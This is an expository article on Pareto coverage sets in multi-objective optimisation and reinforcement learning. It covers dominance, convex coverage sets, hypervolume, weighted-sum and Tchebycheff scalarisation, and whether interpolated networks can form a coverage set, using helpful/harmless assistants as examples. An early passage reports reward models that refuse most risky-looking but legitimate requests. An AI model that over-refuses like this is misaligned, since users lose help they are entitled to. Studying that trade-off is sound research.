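# Pareto coverage sets, and when interpolated solutions can form one

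## Dominance, Pareto fronts and coverage sets

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of problems with more than one goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam on a lake, whose operators want to store water for irrigation, but storing more raises the risk of floods on the shore. Problems like this usually have no single best solution. They have a range of compromises, and improving any of these on one goal means doing worse on another. A Pareto coverage set (PCS) is a collection with at least one solution for every such compromise.

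In machine learning, the goals are usually rewards, numbers that measure how well a trained system does at one thing. The direct way to build a coverage set is to train a separate network for each compromise between rewards. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) argue in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that this takes too much compute for large language models, because users want far more compromises than there are rewards. The rewarded soups method uses less compute by training one network per reward and averaging their weights in varying proportions. Whether the averaged networks form a coverage set is partly an empirical question, but it depends first on what a coverage set must contain.

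### Dominance, the Pareto set and the Pareto front

Developers who want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless often train it with a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models, some on judgements of helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. In one example, an email request, the harmlessness model scored a refusal above an informative answer, and the helpfulness model did the opposite. The harmlessness models were right on 98.67% of test cases that called for a refusal, but on only 5.76% of cases that looked risky and should be answered.

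The same conflict appears in finished assistants. *EvoPref* (2026) describes a method that evolves many variants of a language model and keeps the diverse ones. It reports some variants with helpfulness above 0.85 and harmlessness of 0.76, and others with harmlessness above 0.95 and helpfulness of 0.72. The correlation between the two scores was −0.67. Which kind of variant is better depends on how much each score matters to the person choosing.

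A network with weights θ has a reward vector R(θ), which lists its average rewards. One solution dominates another if it is at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. Anyone who wants more of each reward can discard a dominated solution, however they weigh the rewards against each other. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto set, and their reward vectors form the Pareto front.

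The table shows six imaginary assistants, scored from 0 to 10. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a solution is called a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose what to do. Each assistant here is one policy. The last column uses a preference vector, which sets the weight of each reward. With two rewards, a single number μ is enough, since harmlessness has weight μ and helpfulness has weight 1 − μ.

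| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Which policies dominate it? | Needed in a PCS? | Has the highest weighted sum when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | none | yes | μ ≤ 1/3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | none | B or C | 1/3 ≤ μ ≤ 3/5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | none | B or C | 1/3 ≤ μ ≤ 3/5 |
| D | 5 | 7 | none | yes | never |
| E | 2 | 10 | none | yes | μ ≥ 3/5 |
| F | 6 | 5 | B and C | no | never |

F is not in the Pareto set, because B is better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. D is in the set. It is worse than B on helpfulness and worse than E on harmlessness, but no other policy in the table is at least as good as D on both. So the Pareto set has five policies, A to E, while the Pareto front has four vectors, because B and C share one.

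Researchers use "Pareto set" and "Pareto front" in different ways. Optimisation researchers use them as defined above. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), for example, use "Pareto set" for the solutions and "Pareto front" for their values in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*. (They minimise losses, so their inequalities are reversed.) Reinforcement-learning researchers often use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) define it this way in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, and Hayes and colleagues follow them. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention both usages in a footnote and choose vectors to avoid counting policies like B and C twice. Other reinforcement-learning papers, such as *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*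 (2025), keep the optimisation usage. The meaning of "coverage set" also varies. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, count any collection of undominated reward vectors as a coverage set, even one with large gaps.

From here on, the set means solutions and the front means their reward vectors. The distinction matters especially for interpolation, because interpolation averages networks' weights, while coverage depends on their rewards. Two networks can have very different weights and still have the same reward vector, as B and C might. Researchers mostly look at the front, which has one dimension per reward. They plot or study the Pareto set of a deep network much less often because it lies in a space with one dimension per weight, as Peitz and Hotegni (2024) note in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*.

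Solutions at the ends of the front may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other solution beats them on every reward at once. Suppose someone trains a seventh assistant on helpfulness alone and gets (10, 1). A dominates it, since A is equally helpful and less harmful. But no assistant beats it on both rewards, and it ties with A for the highest helpfulness. Lee and colleagues note that this can happen whenever a reward has zero weight, because training then doesn't favor improvements in that reward, even when they wouldn't lower any other. The networks at the two ends of an interpolated family are often trained on exactly one reward each, so they can have this defect even before they are averaged.

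### Utility functions and coverage sets

Roijers and colleagues start from the user when defining the solution to a multi-objective problem. They prefer this to what they call the axiomatic approach, which simply declares the Pareto set to be the solution. They assume that the person who finally picks a policy does so by some utility function u, which turns a reward vector into a single number, even if that person could never write u down. The developer doesn't know u during training but may know what kind of function it is, and this assumption about users determines what a coverage set must contain. For every utility function of the given kind, some member of the set is best, and each member is best for at least one such function.

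The weakest useful assumption is that u is increasing, so that raising one reward without lowering another never makes the user worse off. Under this assumption, the solution set should be a PCS. In the survey's definition, a PCS is a subset of the Pareto set that contains, for every available policy, a policy that dominates it or has the same reward vector. Both {A, B, D, E} and {A, C, D, E} are PCSs, as is the whole Pareto set, which has one more policy than necessary.

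A PCS is enough for any user whose utility u is increasing, because whatever policy the user would have liked best, the PCS has a member at least as high on every reward, and u can't rank that member lower. No smaller set is enough, because each vector v on the front is the only favorite of some possible user. One such user treats v as a pair of targets and judges each policy by its worse result relative to target. For D, the targets are 5 and 7, and the utility is the smaller of (helpfulness − 5) and (harmlessness − 7). D gets 0, B gets −1, F gets −2, E gets −3 and A gets −5. The same argument works for every v on the front, because any other available vector must fall short of v on at least one reward, or it would dominate v, so its utility is below zero. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof of the same fact for the Tchebycheff function, a standard utility based on the largest weighted shortfall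 from an ideal point.

People often make the much stronger assumption that u is a weighted sum, here (1 − μ) × helpfulness + μ × harmlessness. This is reasonable when rewards have something like prices. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals whose prices change daily. The owner wants the most money, so the day's prices are the preference vector. When u is a weighted sum, it is enough to have a convex coverage set (CCS), which is a set of undominated solutions that includes a best one for every weighted sum. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) make the same distinction between a CCS for weighted sums and a PCS for arbitrary increasing utilities in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*.

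In the table, every PCS contains D, but a CCS needs only A, E and either B or C. The weighted sum for D is 5 + 2μ. This is at least B's sum, 8 − 2μ, only when μ is at least 3/4, and at least E's sum, 2 + 8μ, only when μ is at most 1/2. No μ meets both conditions, so D is never best. It lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from B to E.

Whether D is worth keeping depends on the users. The survey's mine owner can choose between two sites with one mineral each and a poorer site with both, and prefers the poorer site because it serves clients with different interests. No set of prices explains that choice. Similarly, a company that wants the most helpful assistant with a harmlessness of at least 7 wants D. With only a CCS to choose from, it would have to take E and lose three points of helpfulness. A developer who replaces the PCS with a CCS is assuming that users won't want solutions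 like D, and should have some reason to believe that. The practical reason to use a CCS anyway is that the full Pareto set can be prohibitively large to learn, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

### Undominated among what?

Whether a policy is undominated depends on which policies it is compared with, so adding policies can make the Pareto set smaller. For example, if we add a policy G with rewards (9, 7) to the table, it dominates B, C, D and F, and the Pareto set shrinks from five policies to three (A, E and G).

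The enlargement need not involve new training. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White with one situation and three actions, which always give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If a policy must repeat the same action forever, there are three policies and none dominates another. Suppose policies can also alternate between the first two actions, and rewards shrink by a factor γ with each step into the future. Always taking the third action earns 1/(1 − γ) on each reward. Alternating, starting with the first action, earns 3/(1 − γ²) on the first reward and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the second. Both totals exceed 1/(1 − γ) when γ is greater than 1/2, so always taking the third action is then dominated and drops out of the Pareto set. With γ = 0.9, for example, alternating earns about 15.8 and 14.2, compared with 10 and 10 for the third action.

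Choosing between policies at random has the same effect. If we toss a fair coin at the start of each conversation and use B for heads and E for tails, the average rewards are (5, 8), which dominate D. By varying the coin's bias, we can reach every point on the straight lines that join neighbouring members of a CCS. No policy lies above those lines, because it would have a higher weighted sum than every member of the CCS for some μ, which the definition of a CCS rules out. So if users accept coin tosses, we need to store only a CCS and can make the rest of a PCS from it on demand. The two policies must be neighbours, because a coin toss between others can give a dominated result. For example, a toss between A and E gives (6, 6), which B dominates.

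Roijers and colleagues conclude from this result that a PCS is strictly necessary only when several policies are wanted, utility is not a weighted sum, and randomising is not allowed. But the result depends on users caring about average rewards. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who values the product of a treatment's efficacy and its comfort. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, which averages (0.5, 0.5). The other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first dominates on average rewards, but its product is always 0, while the second's is 0.2025, so a patient who will have the treatment only once should choose the second.

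The coin toss between B and E has the same weakness. Its average harmlessness is 8, but half of all conversations go to an assistant that scores 6, so a company that needs at least 7 in every conversation still wants D. This problem doesn't arise for weighted sums, because averaging before or after applying the utility gives the same result. Pareto fronts in this literature are nearly always fronts of average rewards, and the definitions above also use averages.

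Tossing a coin to choose between two networks gives an expected reward vector that is exactly the weighted average of their two reward vectors. Averaging the networks' weights is a different operation, and the definitions don't determine the rewards of the resulting network. They may lie above the straight line between the two vectors or far below it.

The strength of a Pareto optimality claim also depends on the choice of class. Any finite collection of policies, however bad, has members that no other member dominates. If a researcher interpolates between two networks and finds that no interpolated network dominates another, that shows only a trade-off within the interpolated family. For this family to be a PCS of the networks one could have trained, none of those networks may dominate a member, and the family must include every Pareto-optimal trade-off they offer.

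### Approximate coverage and two other measures

With continuous weights, the front usually has infinitely many vectors, so no finite collection of networks can include one for each. Even for finite problems, a complete PCS may contain many policies that hardly differ. Approximations therefore usually allow a small shortfall ε. A collection ε-covers the front if, for every vector on the front, some member is at most ε lower on each reward. The smallest ε for which the collection ε-covers the front is its additive ε-indicator.

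The CCS {A, B, E} leaves out only D, at (5, 7). B, at (8, 6), is higher than D on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness, so ε is 1. The set {B, D, E}, which leaves out A instead, has an ε of 2, because B is 2 below A on helpfulness.

Only shortfalls count here, so B's surplus of 3 on helpfulness is ignored. Reymond and colleagues instead define their indicator using the largest absolute difference between two vectors, which would put B at a distance of 3 from D. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) also uses a distance, defining coverage as the largest distance from any unselected solution to its nearest selected one. Values of ε from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

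ε has a direct meaning for users, provided their utility is reasonably smooth. Suppose u changes by at most L for each unit of distance between reward vectors. With n rewards, the loss from choosing within an ε-covering collection is then at most L × ε × √n: lowering all n rewards by ε moves a vector a distance of ε√n, and some member is at least as good as the lowered vector. The smoothness condition matters. The user with targets of 5 and 7 loses 1 when D is missing, the same as ε. The company with a hard floor of 7 can't use B at all, although B misses the floor by a single point, and it falls back on E.

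Reymond and colleagues point out that the indicator is also very pessimistic, since one badly covered vector determines its value even if the rest of the front is covered perfectly. They add a variant that averages the shortfalls over the front.

Researchers more often report hypervolume. Choose a reference point that is worse than everything of interest. The hypervolume of a collection is the size of the region that lies above the reference point and below at least one member. With two rewards it is an area, and with (0, 0) as the reference point the table's PCS is easy to add up in vertical strips:

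- From helpfulness 0 to 2, E sets the height: 2 × 10 = 20.
- From 2 to 5, D does: 3 × 7 = 21.
- From 5 to 8, B does: 3 × 6 = 18.
- From 8 to 10, A does: 2 × 2 = 4.

The total hypervolume is 63. No subset of these six policies has a larger one, since F and C lie inside the region already counted. In general, the Pareto front has the largest attainable hypervolume. Computing a set's hypervolume doesn't require knowing the front, which explains much of the measure's popularity.

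Hayes and colleagues nevertheless advise against using hypervolume, mainly because an increase in it doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise. Policies at the extremes can add a lot of hypervolume, while a useful policy close to others adds little. The reference point is arbitrary, yet it can even determine which of two collections has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), {A, B, E} has a hypervolume of 60 and {B, D, E} has 59. Measured from (0, 1), they have 50 and 51. When two methods differ by a few per cent of hypervolume, as they often do, it's worth checking whether another reference point would reverse their order.

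Expected utility instead measures a collection by the average utility its users get. Each user has a utility function drawn from an assumed probability distribution and takes the member of the collection that maximizes it. If the utility functions are weighted sums with μ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, {A, B, E} has an expected utility of about 8.13. Adding D leaves this unchanged but raises hypervolume from 60 to 63. Replacing A with D lowers expected utility to 7.80. These values are only as reliable as the assumed distribution. Averaging over weighted sums assumes that no user prefers D, so the results can't show whether a method finds policies like D.

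Real networks add two difficulties. First, reward vectors are estimated from a limited number of trials, and dominance can depend on small differences. If D's true harmlessness were 6 instead of 7, B would dominate it. Hayes and colleagues recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of each policy before anyone chooses among them. Second, the ε-indicator compares a collection with the true front, which is rarely known outside small test problems. Researchers usually substitute the best solutions from the pooled results of all the competing methods. An interpolated family with a small ε by that standard performs nearly as well as the other methods in the comparison, but its ε can grow as soon as someone trains a better network.

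## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can find

Reward-weighted retraining trains a separate network for each preference vector μ to maximize the sum of the rewards weighted by μ. Besides the compute this requires, the method has limits even if every training run finds the true maximum.

### Positive preferences give Pareto-optimal solutions

If θ* maximises μ₁R₁(θ) + … + μₙRₙ(θ) and every μᵢ is greater than zero, then θ* is Pareto-optimal. If some θ′ dominated it, each term μᵢRᵢ would be at least as large at θ′, and at least one would be strictly larger. The sum at θ′ would then exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

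The proof holds for rewards of any shape, so it applies to a network with billions of weights as well as to a table of six assistants. But every preference must be positive, because otherwise a dominated solution can tie for the maximum, like the earlier assistant trained on helpfulness alone. θ* must also be a global maximum, and training may stop at a local one.

### The supporting line

The converse, that every Pareto-optimal solution maximises some weighted sum, is false in general, as Assistant D in the earlier table shows. To see why, we can plot the first reward horizontally and the second vertically, and mark the attainable set (the reward vectors of all available solutions). Vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a line of slope −(1 − μ)/μ. The engineering textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* explains that maximising the weighted sum amounts to fixing this slope and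 pushing the line outward until it just touches the attainable set.

Everything attainable then lies on or below the line, which "supports" the set at the point of contact. If the front has a dent, no line supports the set at a vector inside the dent, because any line through that vector has other attainable vectors above it. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) give a geometrical argument that weighted sums reach all parts of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. They minimise, so the equivalent condition for rewards is that the front bulges outward.

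If the attainable set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members, the front has no dents and every vector v on it maximises some weighted sum. The region of vectors higher than v on every reward is also convex, and it contains nothing attainable, because an attainable vector there would dominate v. A straight line (with more than two rewards, a flat surface) can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. Here it must pass through v, because v is attainable and the region comes arbitrarily close to it. The line defines a weighted sum that is at least as high throughout the region as at v, and no higher than at v for any attainable vector. None of the weights can be negative, because the region extends without limit in the direction of each reward, so a negative weight would make the sum lower than at v somewhere in the region.

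This proof gives non-negative preferences, some of which may be zero. For example, take the quarter disc of vectors with R₁² + R₂² ≤ 1 and neither reward negative. The vector (1, 0) is on the front, but it has the highest weighted sum only when μ, the weight on the second reward, is 0. For any positive μ, a small enough move along the front increases the weighted sum. Raising the second reward from 0 to 0.1 lowers the first by about 0.005, a ratio of 20, while raising it from 0 to 0.01 lowers the first by about 0.00005, a ratio of 200. This ratio grows without limit as the steps shrink.

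*Proper efficiency and the theory of vector maximization* (Geoffrion, 1968) separates such cases from the rest by calling a Pareto-optimal solution "properly" efficient if these exchange rates are bounded, so that any gain on one reward comes with a loss on another of at least some fixed fraction of that gain. When the rewards are concave functions on a convex set, the properly efficient solutions are exactly the maximisers of weighted sums with positive preferences. The improper ones mainly complicate theorems, since on the quarter disc a small enough μ gets arbitrarily close to (1, 0). Dents are a much bigger problem, because no choice of μ gets close to the vectors inside them.

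### An example in which weighted sums miss nearly everything

Consider a model with a single weight θ between 0 and 1 and the rewards

R₁ = exp(−4θ²) and R₂ = exp(−4(1 − θ)²).

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the first reward, R₁, always falls and the second, R₂, always rises, so no θ dominates any other and the Pareto set is the whole interval.

Now maximise (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂. Setting its derivative to zero gives

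μ/(1 − μ) = θ/(1 − θ) × exp(4 − 8θ).

At μ = 1/2, the weighted sum has three stationary points, at θ ≈ 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979. The outer two tie for the maximum, with a value of 0.510, and the middle one is a local minimum, with a value of 0.368. The best θ lies between 0 and 0.021 when μ is below 1/2, and between 0.979 and 1 when μ is above 1/2. Because the best θ never falls between 0.021 and 0.979, sweeping μ finds only about 4% of the Pareto set, however fine the sweep.

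Imperfect training would find slightly more of the trade-offs. If we started at θ = 0 and raised μ slowly, climbing uphill after each change, we would stay on a local maximum after it had stopped being the global maximum. This would take us as far as θ ≈ 0.146, at μ ≈ 0.74, where the local maximum disappears. But for θ between 0.146 and 0.854, the weighted sum has no local maximum at any μ.

The two endpoints here are θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the interpolated weights are θ = λ, and the interpolated family is the entire Pareto set. Interpolation, which takes little compute, can therefore include trade-offs that reward-weighted retraining would never find, no matter how much compute it used.

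However, those trade-offs are only worth having if we can't randomise. Tossing a fair coin between θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives average rewards of about (0.51, 0.51), which dominate the (0.37, 0.37) of θ = 0.5. The best pair to toss between, θ ≈ 0.021 and θ ≈ 0.979, does very slightly better. Mixtures of these two dominate every θ strictly between them. So if we can randomise, the single solutions that stay on the front are exactly the ones that weighted sums found, and the mixtures fill the gap.

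### Random mixtures and the polytope of values

In reinforcement learning, a policy can randomise its actions, and in the standard model this is enough to remove all the dents in the Pareto front. The model is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Each state-action pair has a reward vector r(s, a), and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1.

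For any policy, let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that it spends taking action a in state s. Its reward vector is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. So the rewards are linear in x, although they are not linear in the policy's action probabilities. The possible values of x are the non-negative numbers that satisfy one linear equation per state:

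Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)p(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a),

where p(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. In words, the time spent in a state has to match the rate of arrivals. Linear equations and inequalities like these define a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The attainable reward vectors form a convex polytope too, since they are a linear image of it.

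*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, attain all the corners, assuming the process can start in any state. Every other vector is an average of corners, so a coin toss between deterministic policies can produce it. A single policy that randomises at each step can also produce it. To find that policy, we average the two policies' x and set the probability of action a in state s to x(s, a)/Σₐ x(s, a). This differs from averaging the action probabilities directly, because a policy that visits a state more often has more influence on what the mixture does there.

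A polytope is convex, so every vector on its front maximises some weighted sum. The quarter disc's problem doesn't arise either, because Kubo and colleagues show that on a polytope the preferences can always be strictly positive. But sweeping μ doesn't produce the whole front, because a weighted sum normally has its maximum at a single corner. A whole edge is optimal only if it is exactly parallel to the lines of equal weighted sum, and then all the solutions on the edge tie, so an optimiser may return any of them. As μ changes, the optimum stays at one corner and then jumps to the next. Kubo and colleagues tried 100 preference vectors on a process with four states and two actions, and maximising the weighted sums produced only corners.

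One way to get the rest is to compute the front exactly. Li and colleagues show that neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in just one state. Their algorithm therefore solves a single weighted-sum problem to find one corner on the front, checks all the policies that differ from it in one state, keeps the faces that belong to the front, and moves on to the new corners. With five states and five actions, there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 such neighbours. With two rewards, joining adjacent corners by straight lines then completes the front. With three or more, the algorithm also works out which corners share a face. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find the same structure for long-run average costs, where later costs are not discounted. They also give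 a formula for the mixing coefficient along each edge.

Along these edges, interpolating between two solutions with a single parameter provably works. Suppose two neighbouring policies differ only in state s, and let a mixed policy take the second policy's action there with probability λ. Relative to the first policy, the mixed policy's reward vector changes by λ times its expected discounted number of visits to s, times a fixed vector, which is the gain from taking the new action once and then following the first policy. Since the direction of change is fixed, the rewards move along the straight line from one corner to the other, though not at a constant speed. Because λ interpolates action probabilities in a single state, the argument does not apply to averaging the weights of two networks.

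The polytope also depends on every policy being available. A network of limited size can represent only some policies, and the set of their reward vectors may well have dents, as in the one-weight example. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and that the front may then also have dents that weighted sums can't reach.

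### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation can find trade-offs in a dent. It uses an ideal point I that is higher than any attainable vector on every reward, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from that point, max μᵢ(Iᵢ − Rᵢ). Vectors that are equally good by this measure form a right-angled corner rather than a straight line, so they can reach into the dent.

Any vector v on the front is best for some μ. Setting each μᵢ proportional to 1/(Iᵢ − vᵢ) makes all of v's weighted shortfalls equal. Any other attainable vector is lower than v on at least one reward, so its largest weighted shortfall is greater. Assistant D has rewards (5, 7), so with an ideal point of (11, 11) its shortfalls are 6 and 4. This gives preferences of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. D's largest weighted shortfall is then 2.4, compared with 3.0 for B, 3.6 for E and 5.4 for A.

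Unlike maximising a weighted sum, minimising the largest weighted shortfall can select a dominated solution even when all preferences are positive. With a harmlessness preference of 0.05, assistant A, at (10, 2), has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.95, which comes from helpfulness. A dominated assistant at (10, 1) has the same largest shortfall, because its weighted shortfall in harmlessness is still below 0.95. One remedy is to add a small weighted sum as a tie-breaker, which gives the augmented Chebyshev function. Röpke and colleagues use this function in an algorithm that covers the whole front, including its dents, to within any chosen tolerance.

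Another remedy is to smooth the corner. The smooth Tchebycheff utility that Kubo and colleagues study is

u(R, μ) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(μᵢ(Iᵢ − Rᵢ)/τ),

where τ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches 0, u approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall. For any positive τ, u rises whenever any single reward rises, so its maximiser is never dominated. Kubo and colleagues prove three things about it for finite Markov decision processes with randomised policies.

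- Each positive preference vector has exactly one optimal reward vector, and this vector is Pareto-optimal. Maximising u is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials, which is strictly convex in the rewards, and a strictly convex function has only one minimum on a convex set. Several policies may still share the optimal vector.
- Every vector on the front is optimal for some positive preference vector. The front is supported at each of its vectors by a flat surface with positive preferences, and the μᵢ can be adjusted one at a time until u's level surface is parallel to it.
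- The optimal vector depends Lipschitz-continuously on μ, as long as every μᵢ is at least some δ > 0. This means that a change in μ moves the vector by at most a constant multiple of that change, so the jumps between corners are gone.

The constant in the last result can be very large. Suppose that all attainable rewards lie between 0.1 and 1 below the ideal point and that δ = 0.1. The formula in the proof then gives about 540 for τ = 1 and about 2.2 million for τ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, and the true values may be far lower on real fronts, but the theorem alone isn't enough to work out how many preference vectors are needed. It also allows different values of μ to give the same vector, which can happen over a whole range of μ at a corner of the polytope.

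The second result depends on the polytope assumption. If the front has nonconvex parts, too much smoothing makes the method miss trade-offs there, as a weighted sum does. In the one-weight example with an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal preferences, the best θ is 0.5 when τ = 0.1, but θ = 0 scores better than θ = 0.5 when τ = 1.

Kubo and colleagues maximise u by solving a sequence of weighted-sum problems. At each step, the gradient of u at the current rewards gives the weights, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to the previous one. They prove that, in the method's exact form, the shortfall from the maximum u shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they tested a deep-learning version on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions. It had the best average rank of six methods on hypervolume, at 1.75 compared with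 4.25 for weighted sums. On expected utility, its lead over weighted sums was much smaller, at 3.12 to 3.88.

### Why even steps in μ give uneven steps along the front

Even when the front is smooth and has no dents, so that sweeping μ traces all of it, evenly spaced values of μ are usually a poor choice for training on a limited budget. Das and Dennis trace the problem to the supporting line. The value of μ fixes the slope of the front at the solution, not the solution's position along it. A small change of slope therefore moves the solution a long way where the front is almost straight, while even a large change hardly moves it where the front bends sharply.

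*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) defines the traversal speed v(μ) as the distance the optimal reward vector moves per unit of μ. Integrating the speed from 0 to μ gives the length of front covered, and dividing that by the total length gives the fraction covered, Φ(μ). To get N + 1 evenly spaced solutions, the method trains at the values of μ where Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1.

The speed has an exact formula for a problem with one state, several actions, and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty, which is often included in fine-tuning language models, is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the penalty counts as part of each reward, the speed is √((1 − μ)² + μ²)/β times the variance, under the optimal policy, of the difference between the two rewards. So the solution moves quickly while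 the policy divides its probability between actions that suit different rewards, and slowly once it puts nearly all of it on one action.

For instance, take two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), a reference policy that picks each half the time, and β = 0.1. The optimal probability of the second action is below 2% for μ up to 0.3, then rises to 12% at μ = 0.4, 50% at μ = 0.5 and 88% at μ = 0.6. If we trained eleven policies at μ = 0, 0.1, ..., 1, eight would be nearly deterministic. As β shrinks toward zero, the transition steepens and approaches the polytope's jump from one corner to another.

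The penalty makes the edges reachable, but it usually moves solutions off the front of the original rewards. With a third action whose rewards are (0.3, 0.3), the optimal policy at μ = 1/2 picks that action about 6% of the time and gets (0.487, 0.487), while choosing between the first two actions with equal probability gets (0.5, 0.5). Kubo and colleagues observed this kind of bias in their four-state example, where an earlier method that added a randomness bonus to the weighted sum found solutions between the corners, but not quite on the front.

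Φ is usually unknown in advance, so SURF estimates it. It starts with evenly spaced values of μ, trains each solution for a while, measures the distances between neighbouring reward vectors, and uses those distances to choose better values of μ. Then it continues training from the solutions it already has. The convergence proof assumes that each reward is strongly concave after a suitable change of variables. This assumption also guarantees that weighted sums reach the whole front. Problems with finitely many states and a penalty like the one above satisfy it if the policies visit every state often enough. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the method to more than two rewards and lets the user ask for more solutions in some parts of the front than in others. It also gives conditions under which Tchebycheff preferences map smoothly and one-to-one onto a front, even one with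 dents.

Poor spacing can distort comparisons between retraining and interpolation. Jiang and colleagues compared 16 solutions from each method on deep sea treasure, a small benchmark that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. When they retrained with evenly spaced values of μ, the longest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times the shortest, and the hypervolume was 1.83 (in thousandths). SURF reduced the ratio to 1.45 and raised the hypervolume to 3.87 with the same amount of training. A rewarded soup had the most even spacing, with a ratio of 1.04. Although its solutions were not on the front, its hypervolume was 3.10, well above that of retraining with evenly spaced values of μ.

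The other experiments show less of this effect. On a task that trades fishing against collecting wood, all the methods had almost the same hypervolume. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to write summaries, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the source. SURF roughly halved the unevenness there, but its hypervolume was 4.03, against 3.76 for evenly spaced values of μ, which is a small difference given standard deviations above 0.3 between evaluation batches. The soup reached only 0.75, so the retraining baseline would have beaten it easily with either choice of μ.

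## When the Pareto-optimal solutions form a single curve

In the earlier one-weight example, moving θ from 0 to 1 passed through the whole Pareto set. An interpolated family is also always a continuous path, because changing λ moves the weights continuously from one endpoint to the other. With more than one weight, a path between two endpoints can have many shapes, the simplest being a straight line. It helps to know when a path of any shape can be a PCS before asking when a straight one can.

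### A criterion for two rewards

Let θ(t) be a path through weight space, with t going from 0 to 1, and suppose both rewards change continuously along it. The solutions on the path form a PCS if

- θ(0) has the highest R₁ of all available solutions and θ(1) has the highest R₂, and
- no available solution dominates any solution on the path, including the two at its ends.

To prove this, take any vector v = (v₁, v₂) on the front. Its first reward v₁ can't exceed R₁(θ(0)), which is the maximum. It also can't be lower than R₁(θ(1)), because θ(1) would then dominate v, being better on the first reward and at least as good on the second. So v₁ lies between R₁(θ(1)) and R₁(θ(0)). Since R₁(θ(t)) changes continuously with t, the intermediate value theorem implies that R₁(θ(t)) = v₁ for some t. If θ(t) and v then differed on the second reward, the higher one would dominate the lower, but nothing dominates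 either of them. So R(θ(t)) = v.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the path or require concave rewards. The path may even stay at one reward vector for a while as the weights change, which matters for neural networks.

The criterion is also close to necessary. If the front includes a vector with the highest R₁ and one with the highest R₂, any path that is a PCS must pass through solutions with those vectors, and the part of the path between those solutions meets both conditions. The front must also be connected, since a continuous path of solutions gives a continuous path of reward vectors.

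An approximate version is more useful in practice, because a trained network is rarely exactly optimal. Suppose θ(0) has the highest R₁, θ(1) is within ε of the highest R₂, and for each point on the path, any available solution with at least as high an R₁ has an R₂ at most ε higher. Then the path ε-covers the front. The same proof works. If v₁ is at least R₁(θ(1)), some θ(t) matches v on R₁ and is at most ε lower on R₂. If v₁ is smaller, θ(1) has a higher R₁ than v and is at most ε lower on R₂.

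### How many parameters the Pareto set needs

If θ is Pareto-optimal and the weights can move freely in every direction, some preference vector μ makes the weighted gradients cancel:

μ₁∇R₁(θ) + … + μₘ∇Rₘ(θ) = 0.

At a Pareto-optimal θ, there are nonnegative preferences, summing to 1, for which the weighted sum of the m reward gradients is zero. Otherwise, a small step in some direction would raise all m rewards at once. This is true even in a dent of the front, where θ doesn't maximise the weighted sum of the rewards. If θ has d weights, the condition gives d equations. The unknowns are the d weights and m − 1 free preferences, so the solutions generally form a set with m − 1 dimensions.

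Roy, So and Ma (2023), in *Optimization on Pareto sets*, show that for strongly concave rewards (defined below) the pairs (θ, μ) that satisfy these equations form a smooth surface of exactly this dimension. If we keep only the weights θ, the surface can cross itself, even with three quadratic rewards and two weights. Without concavity, the dimension count still holds wherever the derivatives satisfy a rank condition, according to *On the hierarchical structure of Pareto critical sets* (2018), which also gives examples of curves that cross where the condition fails. In the typical non-concave case, the solutions that no nearby solution dominates form a set of dimension m − 1 with borders and corners (Lovison and Pecci, 2014, *Hierarchical stratification of Pareto sets*).

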